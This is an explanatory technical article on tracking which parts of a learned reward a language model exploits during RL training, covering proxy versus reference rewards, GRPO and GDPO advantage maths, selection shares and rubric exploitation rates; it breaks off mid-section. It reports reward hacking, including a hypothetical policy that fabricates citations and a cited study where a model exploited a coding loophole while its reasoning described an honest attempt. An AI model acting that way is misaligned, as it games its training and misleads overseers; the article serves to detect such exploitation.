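# How to track which parts of a learned reward an agent exploits during training

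## What is being tracked, and why a rising reward does not show it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this method late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. In some settings the reward is very nearly what people want, as when a chess program is rewarded for winning. Most of what people ask of language models has no such measure, so developers train a second model to estimate quality, or have an existing model act as judge, and use its scores as the reward. Those scores contain errors, and exploiting them may be the easiest way to raise the reward during training.

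Average reward can rise during training because the model is getting better at the task, or because it has found a phrase, layout or type of answer that scores higher than it deserves. Tracking exploitation means telling these cases apart during the run and identifying which part of the reward gives the undeserved points.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates one or more complete outputs, called *rollouts*, for each prompt. A scorer then grades every rollout. The scorer may be a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs, or a *verifier*, meaning a test suite or judge model that checks whether an output meets a stated requirement. The training algorithm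 then changes the policy's weights to make the better-scoring rollouts more probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward usually applies to the whole response. A 600-word answer gets one number, which doesn't show whether the reward came from a correct diagnosis or a reassuring last sentence. Training makes the whole answer more likely in either case.

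The scale of a reward model needs some care too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, give the standard formula for the probability that people prefer output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ on prompt $x$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit people's choices equally well, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. If one answer scores 4.2 and a later one scores 5.1, the reward model predicts that people would pick the later one about 71% of the time, but no one has asked people to compare them.

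Because the scorer is fallible, developers usually hold the policy near its starting point. They subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the program takes each rollout's log-probability under the current policy, subtracts its log-probability under the starting model, and averages. The result is large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to home. According to Lambert, most implementations of training on human feedback still used this penalty in 2026. It is not universal, though: *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient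 Reasoning* (2026) argues that training for efficient reasoning may not need it.

The algorithm still has to turn scores into changes. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in that work), and each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

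$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four rollouts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

Now suppose the four score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The last rollout's advantage is 1.73, larger than any in the first group, even though it scored only 0.01 higher than the others. The advantage would also be 1.73 if the gap were half a point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When rollouts are otherwise tied, a tiny excess reward for some trick is therefore enough to steer the update. Once the policy has learned the trick and every rollout in a group uses it, the extra reward raises each score and the mean equally, so it no longer affects the advantage.

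### Proxy reward and reference reward

The *proxy reward* is the reward that training optimises. A *reference reward*, which many papers call the gold reward, is a stronger and costlier measure of quality that developers use to check the proxy and never train on. Developers keep both mainly because of cost. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran its gold judge only every 20 steps, on a separate set of prompts, because that judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

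A reference reward can also be wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models and called it "a stronger reference, not ground truth". A reference judge that is always too harsh by the same amount does little harm because, as Yang and colleagues note, a constant bias shifts the whole curve and cannot make it bend downward while the proxy rises. Errors that change as the policy changes do more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes training against judges that reason before scoring, in which the policy's outputs came to fool the gold judge too and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A widening gap between proxy and reference is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a narrow gap is of its absence.

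The formal definition of the problem comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there is some change of policy that one of them scores as an improvement and the other as a deterioration. In symbols, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if there exist $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$ such that

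$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no hacking is possible. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

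Unhackable pairs are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains every policy, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so a developer cannot use the definition to tell whether a given run has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls for a definition that starts from a reasonable proxy and sets a threshold for the true reward below which hacking has occurred.

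For monitoring, *exploitation* can be defined as gaining proxy reward through some part of it without a matching gain in reference reward. *Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, is exploitation that has become a learned behaviour.

### Rise, peak and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how real quality changes as a policy trains against a flawed reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

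The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a larger $b$ brings it sooner. Nothing on the proxy's own curve marks the spot.

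Random error in the scores would not produce this shape. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, then under mild assumptions a higher proxy score would still go with a higher true reward, though not as high as the score suggests. A fall in the true reward requires something more, such as outputs that the proxy scores wrongly in a consistent direction and that the agent can learn to produce.

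The KL penalty did not fix this either. In their runs, it acted much like stopping early and did not increase the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Distance is also a crude measure, because a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same rise and fall with a newer kind of reward, in which a judge scores outputs against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) return to the 2022 setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the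 proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. They selected among outputs from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the formula is more useful for planning budgets than for predicting a live run. Still, it suggests that collecting more preference data will postpone overoptimisation only modestly.

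### What "part of the reward" means

Curves of total reward do not show where the undeserved points come from. "Part of the reward" can mean three things, and the example of a teacher marking essays illustrates each.

Suppose a teacher gives separate marks for spelling, argument and use of sources, and adds them up. Each of these marks is a *component*, and a pupil can gain ten points on spelling alone. Suppose instead that she gives one overall mark, which tends to be higher when the handwriting is neat, though she doesn't notice this. Neatness is then a *feature*, a property that affects the mark without being listed on any mark sheet. Finally, suppose a few pupils write about beekeeping, which she knows nothing about. Those essays form a *region* where her marks are guesses, probably all wrong in the same direction.

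Components are the easiest to see in AI training because the program computes them separately. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained coding models on two reward components. One rewarded passing the tests, and the other, with a quarter of the weight, rewarded putting the model's thinking in the requested format.

Features and regions can both be defined from how a reward model computes its score. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as turning a prompt and output into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, 4,096 of them for a model such as LLaMA 7B. The score is a weighted sum of that list, $r = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. A feature can be a direction in the space of these lists along which the score rises, and a region is a set of outputs whose lists lie close together. The weights $\eta$ are learned from pairs of outputs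 that people judged, so little evidence supports the scores of outputs far from any of those pairs.

A faulty region can be very small and still matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies control problems such as driving and observes that a reward that leads to very poor behaviour may need correcting on only a few transitions (steps from one situation to the next). In one example, the reward is average vehicle speed, a stand-in for smooth traffic, and a policy could raise it by having vehicles block the highway's on-ramps.

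The three meanings overlap. A reward model may be one component among several and have features and regions of its own.

### Two runs with the same curve

Developers include a component in the reward because they want the policy to collect it, so a component can produce most of a gain without being exploited. The component is being exploited if the reference reward does not rise to match the gain.

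Two hypothetical runs train a model to answer medical questions. The proxy reward is 0.7 times the share of answers that a judge calls accurate, plus 0.3 times the share that contain a citation. The reference reward uses the same weights, but a person looks up each citation and counts only the genuine ones.

| | Start of both runs | End of run A | End of run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
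| Answers with a citation | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers with a genuine citation | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Proxy reward | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reference reward | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The policy has learned to cite its sources in run A and to make them up in run B. The reward curves can be identical at every step. Splitting the reward into its two components would not distinguish the runs either, since citations account for the whole gain in both, but it would show that the citations need checking. Real runs will usually produce a mix of genuine and false new citations, so the useful quantity is the share of the gain that comes from citations confirmed as genuine.

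### Why a narrow exploit matters

A model that learns an exploit such as inventing citations may also start to misbehave in other ways. Golechha and colleagues say Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the reward in its production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. When they tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models and coding tasks with three deliberate loopholes, most runs learned to hack, but the broader misbehaviour varied. One model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on one evaluation, while the largest model they prompted to hack, with 120 billion, showed little increase. They also found that adding a KL penalty could produce a model that used the loophole while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. It seems fair to treat the spread as a real risk of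 unknown size, and to be wary of relying on a model's own reasoning to reveal an exploit.

### What a monitor has to find out

A *monitor* is any automatic procedure that scores rollouts, or saved copies of the policy, for signs of exploitation. It has to show three things that the reward curve does not. The first is which part of the reward the gain comes from. In the medical runs it comes from citations, and without knowing that, nobody would know to look them up. The second is whether the gain is real, as judged by something stronger than the scorer that rewarded it. The third is which rollouts the gain comes from, so that a developer can read them and remove them from the next update or correct their scores.

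The last question is whether the exploit is about to grow. An exploit that appears in one of 64 rollouts barely changes the average reward. But if the other 63 have equal rewards, GRPO gives that one rollout an advantage of 7.9, the largest possible in a group of 64.

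## Splitting a reward gain among the components of the reward

When a reward has several components, the easiest first step is to check which have risen on average. However, a component that has risen may not be driving the updates. It may have risen only because outputs that score well on it also tend to score well on something else that training rewards more strongly. Or it may have stopped affecting the updates long ago and still account for most of the gain since the start of training.

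### Three questions about a component

*Accounting* asks in which component the gain appears. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the gain between two saved copies of the policy splits exactly:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k w_k\, \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

A component's accounting share is its term divided by the total. In both medical runs described earlier, citations had an accounting share of 100%. You can calculate it by logging the average of each component, before any weighting or normalising, on a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. Averages from the training batches also work, but they are noisier because the prompts change at every step.

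*Selection* concerns which component the next update favours. This depends on how the current rollouts for a prompt differ, so averages are not enough. Measuring it requires logging each rollout's prompt, its score on every component and the advantage the algorithm gave it.

The *counterfactual* question is what would have happened without the component. Answering it requires training again from the same starting model with the component removed, preferably with several random seeds. Scoring the removed component in the new run is still useful, even though it no longer counts toward the reward, because its score may rise anyway. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison for image captions in *BalCapRL*. Their full reward covers the correctness of a caption's statements, how much of a reference caption it includes, and the quality of its language. Variants trained with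 individual components removed tended to gain on one measure of caption quality while losing ground or gaining little on others.

Within one run, a component's share of the gain since the start can differ a lot from its effect on the current update. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one reward component for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The length component nearly reached its maximum score within about 100 of the 500 steps. It still accounted for a large part of the gain after that, but it had no effect on the update in any group of rollouts where every answer was within the limit.

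### Deriving the selection share

Take a single prompt $x$, and imagine an update that multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\eta R(x,y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)}}{Z_\eta(x)}$$

Here $Z_\eta(x)$ is the rescaling factor and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It is a reasonable idealisation of reinforcement learning, because the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ is the starting model tilted by $\eta = 1/\beta$. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gives this standard result for a reward that encourages a model to follow hints.

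Now let $g$ be anything measurable on an output, such as the number of citations in it. Its mean under the tilted policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \frac{\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)}\, g(y)}{\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta R(x,y)}}$$

Differentiating this quotient gives $\mathbb{E}_\eta[gR] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[R]$, which is the definition of a covariance:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(g, R)$$

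Citations become more common if, among answers to the same prompt, the ones with more citations score higher. A difference between prompts, such as medical questions getting more citations and higher rewards than cooking questions, doesn't train the policy to cite more, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. One therefore has to compute the covariance within each prompt's group of rollouts and then average over prompts.

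Putting a component $r_k$ in place of $g$ and writing out $R$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R) = w_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)$$

The first term is the component's direct effect on itself. The remaining terms are the rise it gets from being correlated with other rewarded components. Multiplying by $w_k$ and adding up over all components gives $\mathrm{Cov}(R,R)$, which is $\mathrm{Var}(R)$. The selection share of component $k$ is therefore

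$$s_k = \frac{w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

and the shares sum to one. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, arrive at nearly the same expression from another direction. They show that with unit weights and a large group, the correlation between a component and GRPO's advantage is $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,R)$ divided by the standard deviations of the component and the total.

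GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which leaves the shares for a single prompt unchanged but affects how much each prompt counts in a batch. To compute shares for a whole batch, it is best to replace $R$ with the logged advantages $A$, average $w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, A)$ over the prompts, and then convert the averages into shares. A covariance from one group of eight rollouts is very noisy, so the average should cover at least a full batch.

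The quantity $g$ need not be part of the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for right answers. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. They then tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. When suggestions had been right 75% or 90% of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong one in two of the three runs. At 50%, it did so in one of three, and at 10% and 25%, the effect of changing the suggestion stayed near zero. Following the suggestion was not itself rewarded, but it correlated with being right in the runs where most suggestions were right.

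### A worked example

Suppose a reward adds up scores for correctness, completeness and style, each with a weight of one. Among rollouts for the same prompt, the scores have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The correlation is 0.2 between correctness and completeness, 0.5 between completeness and style, and zero between correctness and style. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, so completeness and style have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04.

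| | Correctness | Completeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct term | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| From correlated components | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Covariance with the total | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.200 |
| Selection share | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Share if each component is normalised first | 27% | 39% | 34% |

The variance of the total is 0.298, the sum of the three covariances. Although the three components have equal weights, two thirds of the pull is towards style and only a twentieth is towards correctness. More than half of the pull towards completeness comes from its correlation with the other two components, and nearly all of that comes from style. If the completeness score rises in this run, it may be worth checking whether the answers are fuller or just more polished.

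The *effective number of components*, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, measures concentration as a single number. Economists use the same formula to express how many equal-sized firms a market is equivalent to. It is 3 when all three shares are equal and 1 when one component has all the pull. Here it is about 1.9. Normalising each component to a standard deviation of one before computing the shares raises it to about 2.9.

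The example also shows why a selection share can't replace a counterfactual run. Removing style from the reward would increase the pull on completeness from 0.15 to 0.18 per unit of advantage. The covariance of completeness with the total would fall from 0.084 to 0.044, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which would fall proportionally more, from 0.55 to 0.24. These numbers apply only to the first step, and by the hundredth, policies trained with and without style could be writing quite different answers.

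### Exact for a tilt, approximate for a network

The derivation is exact for a policy that can change each output's probability separately and does so by tilting. The same relation is the main term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that when individuals keep their traits, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. The relation also follows from the replicator equation, in which each type grows at a rate proportional to its success minus the average. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that PPO, the algorithm that GRPO modifies, follows the replicator equation when its steps become very small.

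*No Free Lunch* (2025) applies the idea to entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. For a small step size $\eta$, entropy changes by about $-\eta$ times the covariance between an output's log-probability and its advantage. This assumes a natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the output probabilities rather than the network's weights.

Language models usually train by other methods, and this weakens the formula in several ways.

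A network uses the same weights for all its outputs, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others, including answers to other prompts. Ordinary gradient steps would differ from a tilt even without this sharing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) finds that when each option has its own adjustable number, gradient ascent resembles the replicator equation but doesn't match it. In the two-class model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the probability $p$ of a class of outputs changes at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$, where the replicator equation has $p(1-p)$. The extra factor of $p(1-p)$ is a quarter when $p$ is one half and about a hundredth when $p$ is 1%. The covariance formula will therefore tend to overstate how fast rare kinds of output move compared with common ones.

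GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. Clipping can itself change the policy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses its effect on entropy. The KL penalty is easier to handle because it behaves like an extra component, $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which a developer can log on the same scale as the advantages.

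For entropy, all this apparently matters a good deal in practice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) plotted actual changes in entropy against the covariances that should predict them and found generally weak rank correlations. It suggests that the correlations are weak because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while actual training uses a different optimiser.

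A different version of the formula is exact for any update. Let $\omega$ be an output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Then

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}(g, \omega)$$

provided that the way of scoring $g$ stays the same and that the new policy writes nothing the old one could not have written. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses this identity for tilted distributions, and Soubki and colleagues tested it on GRPO. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and followed 15 features of its internal activations over 20 updates. The covariance predicted the change from one update to the next with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. To keep the scoring fixed, they froze the part of the network that produced the features, which they say may be impractical in realistic training. They also say that the method accounts for changes and does not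 forecast them. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, since an exact identity leaves only sampling error to explain any gap.

The scorer for a reward component normally stays the same during training, so developers don't need to freeze it. If they retrain a reward model halfway through, the identity has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta r_k]$, for the part of the gain that comes from the new scoring.

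It seems sensible to calculate both versions at a few saved checkpoints. $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, A)$ needs only the logged rollouts and can be computed before the update. $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, \omega)$ can be computed only after the update, because it needs the new policy's probabilities for the old rollouts. If both rank the components in the same order, $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, A)$ is probably good enough for the rest of the run. On very long outputs, $\omega$ is the product of thousands of small changes and can be extremely noisy, so this check works best with short answers or adjacent checkpoints.

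### Saturated components, noisy components and GDPO

A component that gives every rollout in a group the same score, whether all pass or all fail, has no variance and no covariance with anything, so it doesn't affect the update. In the coding runs by Golechha and colleagues, the format component had a quarter of the weight of the tests. But in a group where no rollout passes the tests, only format can affect the update, and GRPO cancels its smaller weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

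The opposite problem is a component with a large variance. If two uncorrelated components have equal weight and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, the second accounts for 94% of the variance in the total reward, and so has most of the influence on training. Ichihara and colleagues found a case of this in English-to-Japanese translation. They rewarded accuracy and readability, and readability scores varied more in the training curves they show. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it produced a simple English sentence instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model that wasn't used in training rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 36% of the time.

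MO-GRPO addresses this by normalising each component within its group before adding them up. In the same test, the judge preferred its translations 69% of the time.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) makes the same change and adds a step. For each prompt, it subtracts the group mean from each component, divides by that component's standard deviation, and takes the weighted sum. The added step normalises this sum over the whole batch so that adding components does not make the updates larger.

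This also keeps distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail components and two rollouts, and the first rollout fails both components. GRPO computes the same pair of advantages whether the second rollout passes one component or both. GDPO's advantages before the batch step are twice as large when the second rollout passes both as when it passes one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, models learned to call software tools, with reward components for making the right call and for using the required format. Averaged over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Models trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant that some developers prefer for other reasons, never learned the format. On coding problems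 with three reward components, programs from models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO programs had fewer bugs and the GDPO answers exceeded the length limit less often on all four benchmarks.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. On problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, so GDPO's advantage in accuracy came mostly from avoiding a loss. Both methods greatly reduced the share of overlong answers, from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. With either method, correctness dropped early in training while the length component rose sharply. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

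Changing the weights did not help much either. For a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight on the length reward to three quarters or half of its original value hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME. Only cutting it to a quarter made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With that rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above both GRPO with the same rule (53.3%) and the untrained model (55.4%), but the share of its answers that ran over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

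Normalising also has a drawback. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when the rewards for a prompt vary little, dividing by their standard deviation makes the update noisier, in inverse proportion to the variance. Under GDPO, this applies to each component separately. If 15 of 16 rollouts meet the length limit, the length component is almost saturated, yet after normalising it has the same variance as any other component, and the one long answer scores −3.9 on it. The component stops affecting the update only when all 16 rollouts meet the limit. Switching to GDPO will also increase the influence of a small component with an exploitable flaw, so the developer needs to recalculate the shares from the normalised scores.

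Two other papers propose refinements. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still implicitly weights the rewards and lets conflicting components interfere with one another's updates. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects for correlations between components and can be combined with GDPO, though the paper does not find that combining them is always better.

### A separate value function for each component

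Splitting a reward by component is an older idea in reinforcement learning, where it grew up around tasks that involve many actions in a row, such as controlling a robot. There, the reward for an action may arrive long after it. Many algorithms therefore learn a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, usually with later rewards discounted. When the reward is a weighted sum, the Q-function is one too:

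$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(s,a)$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so an agent can learn a separate prediction for each component of the reward and add them up to choose its actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Juozapaitis and colleagues used such predictions in 2019 to explain an agent's decisions. The 2025 method also splits each prediction by time step, to show when the agent expects each kind of reward.

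*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses the separate predictions to find faults in training. It defines a component's *influence* as how much removing that component would change the direction of the next improvement to the agent's action. A component can have a large predicted reward and almost no influence if the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The same applies to a saturated component in GRPO.

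One of their examples is a simulated two-legged robot walking over obstacles. It gets a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had much more influence and the prediction for forward movement stayed near zero, which suggested that the robot was learning to stand still. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on.

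In another, an agent lands a spacecraft. Its predictions for most components matched the rewards it later received, but its prediction for a successful landing stayed flat near the end of the episode, when it should have changed. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. A single prediction for the total reward would have made this much harder to find. In the same task, the influence of the rewards for angle, position and speed never faded, although these rewards are there only to guide the agent towards a landing. MacGlashan and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

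Learning many predictions is harder than learning one, and the method did worse than the ordinary algorithm until it included two corrections. The predictions are also estimates made under the current policy, so changing the reward weights afterwards does not show what a policy trained with the new weights would do.

Sometimes only the total reward is available. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained agents to find their own split in Atari games. In *Seaquest*, a submarine scores by rescuing divers and shooting sharks. One learned part of the reward dominated near the surface, where the submarine drops off divers and takes on oxygen, and the other dominated when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen. But the split depends on an added term that pushes the parts to favour different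 actions, so it may not match the components a designer would have chosen.

For a language model that writes one answer and gets one score per component, separate Q-functions add little, because nothing happens between the answer and the reward. They could be more useful for agents that take many steps. If a coding agent edits a test file, the predicted reward for passing tests might rise at that step while the predicted reward for code quality stays the same. GRPO doesn't train a Q-function, so a developer would have to train one alongside the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the predictions are less informative about an agent's decisions when the algorithm learns directly from the rewards received, as GRPO does.

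### Where the shares mislead

Raising one component can lower another. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 0.4, a second has 0.1, and their correlation is −0.5. With unit weights, their selection shares are 108% and −8%, so training lowers the second component even though its weight in the reward is positive. The effective number of components comes out below one, which is meaningless, so when any share is negative it is better to report the signed shares and omit the effective number.

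In GRPO, strong negative correlations between components can also shrink the standard deviation of the total reward almost to zero, and dividing by it then turns noise into large advantages (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026). GDPO normalises each component before adding them, but this does not always help. Suppose two of three rollouts pass only the first component and the third passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues offer this as a case where GDPO would preserve the difference. However, each rollout's two normalised scores are nonzero but exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

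Rewards that are not sums also need care. When a model earns the length reward only for correct answers, the length term can rise without any change in length. If 90% of answers are short enough throughout and correctness goes from 40% to 60%, the term rises from 0.36 to 0.54, assuming right and wrong answers are equally likely to be short. The formulas still add up, but they attribute the improvement in correctness to length. Ye and colleagues use a similar rule in reverse, rewarding good language only when a caption's length is within a set range of the reference caption's. In such cases it helps to log the term both with and without its condition.

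A concentrated gain can be genuine, as in the medical run that learned to cite real sources. In the translation experiments, a Japanese model trained with ordinary GRPO gained on ease of reading, from 0.70 to 0.86, and lost accuracy, from 0.66 to 0.62. Its scores moved in the same directions as those of the model that had stopped writing Japanese, but the outside judge preferred the trained model's translations 66% of the time.

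## Checking newly satisfied criteria against stronger judges

Component shares show which part of the reward a gain came from, but the translation experiments needed an outside judge to show whether the gain was genuine. Rubric rewards allow a finer check because the training verifier gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A developer can ask stronger judges the same questions and find out which criteria the verifier wrongly marked as met.

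### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric. In RubricHub, the public collection behind most of the experiments below, language models wrote the criteria, and a medical prompt has about 30 of them on average. One criterion might require the answer to list at least three symptoms, and another to advise seeing a doctor. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the verifier returns $g_k = 1$ if it judges that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The usual reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explain. Mahmoud and colleagues use this version:

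$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A negative weight marks something undesirable, such as an invented source, and an answer earns those points by leaving it out. Every weight in their data was positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the verifier credited.

### The exploitation rate

The untrained model already meets some criteria, and those say nothing about what training is teaching. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the training verifier has just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, they take the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The training verifier grades each answer against its rubric, and so does a panel of three leading models from different companies. For each criterion at checkpoint $t$, they define three indicators:

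- $S_t = 1$ if the training verifier credits the criterion.
- $N_t = S_t\,(1 - S_{t-1})$, which is 1 if the verifier credits it now and did not at the previous checkpoint.
- $J_t = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it.

The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

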